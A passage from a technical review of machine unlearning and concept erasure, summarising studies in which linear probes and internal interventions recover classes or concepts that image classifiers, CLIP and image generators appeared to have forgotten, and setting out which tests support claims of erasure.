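A successful probe can also mislead, because a network can represent a class that it has never seen. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one CIFAR-10 class and then trained linear probes on the features in the last layer. The probes had labelled examples of all the classes, including the forgotten one. The table shows accuracy on that class in percent:

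| Model | Own output | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained on random labels for the class | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Features projected away from the class | 0.0 | 61.8 |
| Trained from scratch without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 |

The model in the last row never learned the class, yet the probe identified it in 77% of cases, presumably because features learned from cars and ships help considerably in recognising a truck. Probe results should therefore be compared with those for a model that never learned the class, and by that standard the projection did well here. With random labels, the features still contained almost everything the original model had learned.

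CLIP is hard to retrain without dog data, so this comparison is rarely available for large models. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied a network small enough to trace each feature. The network compressed 16 features into four numbers and reconstructed them, and was then trained to stop outputting one feature. When the compression step was kept fixed during this training, restoring a single output parameter raised the AUROC for that feature from 50.5% to 81.5%. When training could also change the compression step, the same repair no longer worked and a linear probe fell from 86.7% to 51.1%, though more flexible probes still found traces. Training the encoder can therefore weaken a concept in a way that editing the output can't, which favours ICED's approach over CCUP's if the aim is to change what the model represents.

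### Image generators that seemed to forget

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined whether image generators can still draw a concept after it has been erased. They audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts, including objects, artistic styles, copyrighted characters and nudity, using only cases where the edited generator no longer produced the concept from an ordinary prompt. They then tested whether they could bring the concept back by intervening in the generator's internal computation, without retraining it or changing the prompt.

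An automatic detector found the concept again in 40 of the 67 testable combinations of method and concept. It did so in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted material. The total is somewhat generous because it counts a combination if either of two versions of the audit succeeded; separately, one succeeded in 22 cases and the other in 37.

The detector could also respond to fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. In a new test on one method that had erased "cat", the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures after the intervention and in none of the 48 controls. In a separate sample, human raters judged that 10 of 20 pictures showed both a cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 controls.

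These results show that a generator can stop drawing a concept when prompted for it and still be able to draw it. They don't show how much of the concept the generator retains, because the intervention used information from the original model and may have supplied part of what was missing. Shi and colleagues leave that question open. The low rates for styles don't prove erasure either, since another kind of intervention might succeed. Adding a simpler direction to the generator's activations recovered several painters' styles that the main audit missed.

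### Which tests would support each claim?

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score for the name is zero | Inner products of the edited embeddings with the name, its synonyms and longer descriptions | Whatever a trained classifier could find |
| No linear classifier can recover the concept | Linear probes at chance on new labelled examples, both overall and within groups | Nonlinear classifiers |
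| The model can no longer recognise or produce the concept | Failed attempts to recover it with example images, indirect prompts, light retraining and internal interventions | Methods that nobody has tried |

Zero covariance on the fitting data is a useful check that LEACE was applied correctly, but evidence of linear erasure has to come from new examples. If the embedding will go into another neural network, the tests should include nonlinear probes as well as linear ones, because the network can use nonlinear traces of the concept.

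*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) includes a test that would suit CCUP. It averages the features of a few pictures of the forgotten class and checks whether new pictures of that class lie closest to the average. For CLIP, the test would replace the name "Buddha" with the average embedding of several photographs of Buddha statues. If CLIP then recognised other Buddha statues, the projection would have removed the link to the name but not CLIP's ability to recognise the object.

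To show that a model uses a concept, researchers instead remove the concept and measure what gets worse. *LEACE* erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The control matters because almost any edit to a network does some damage.
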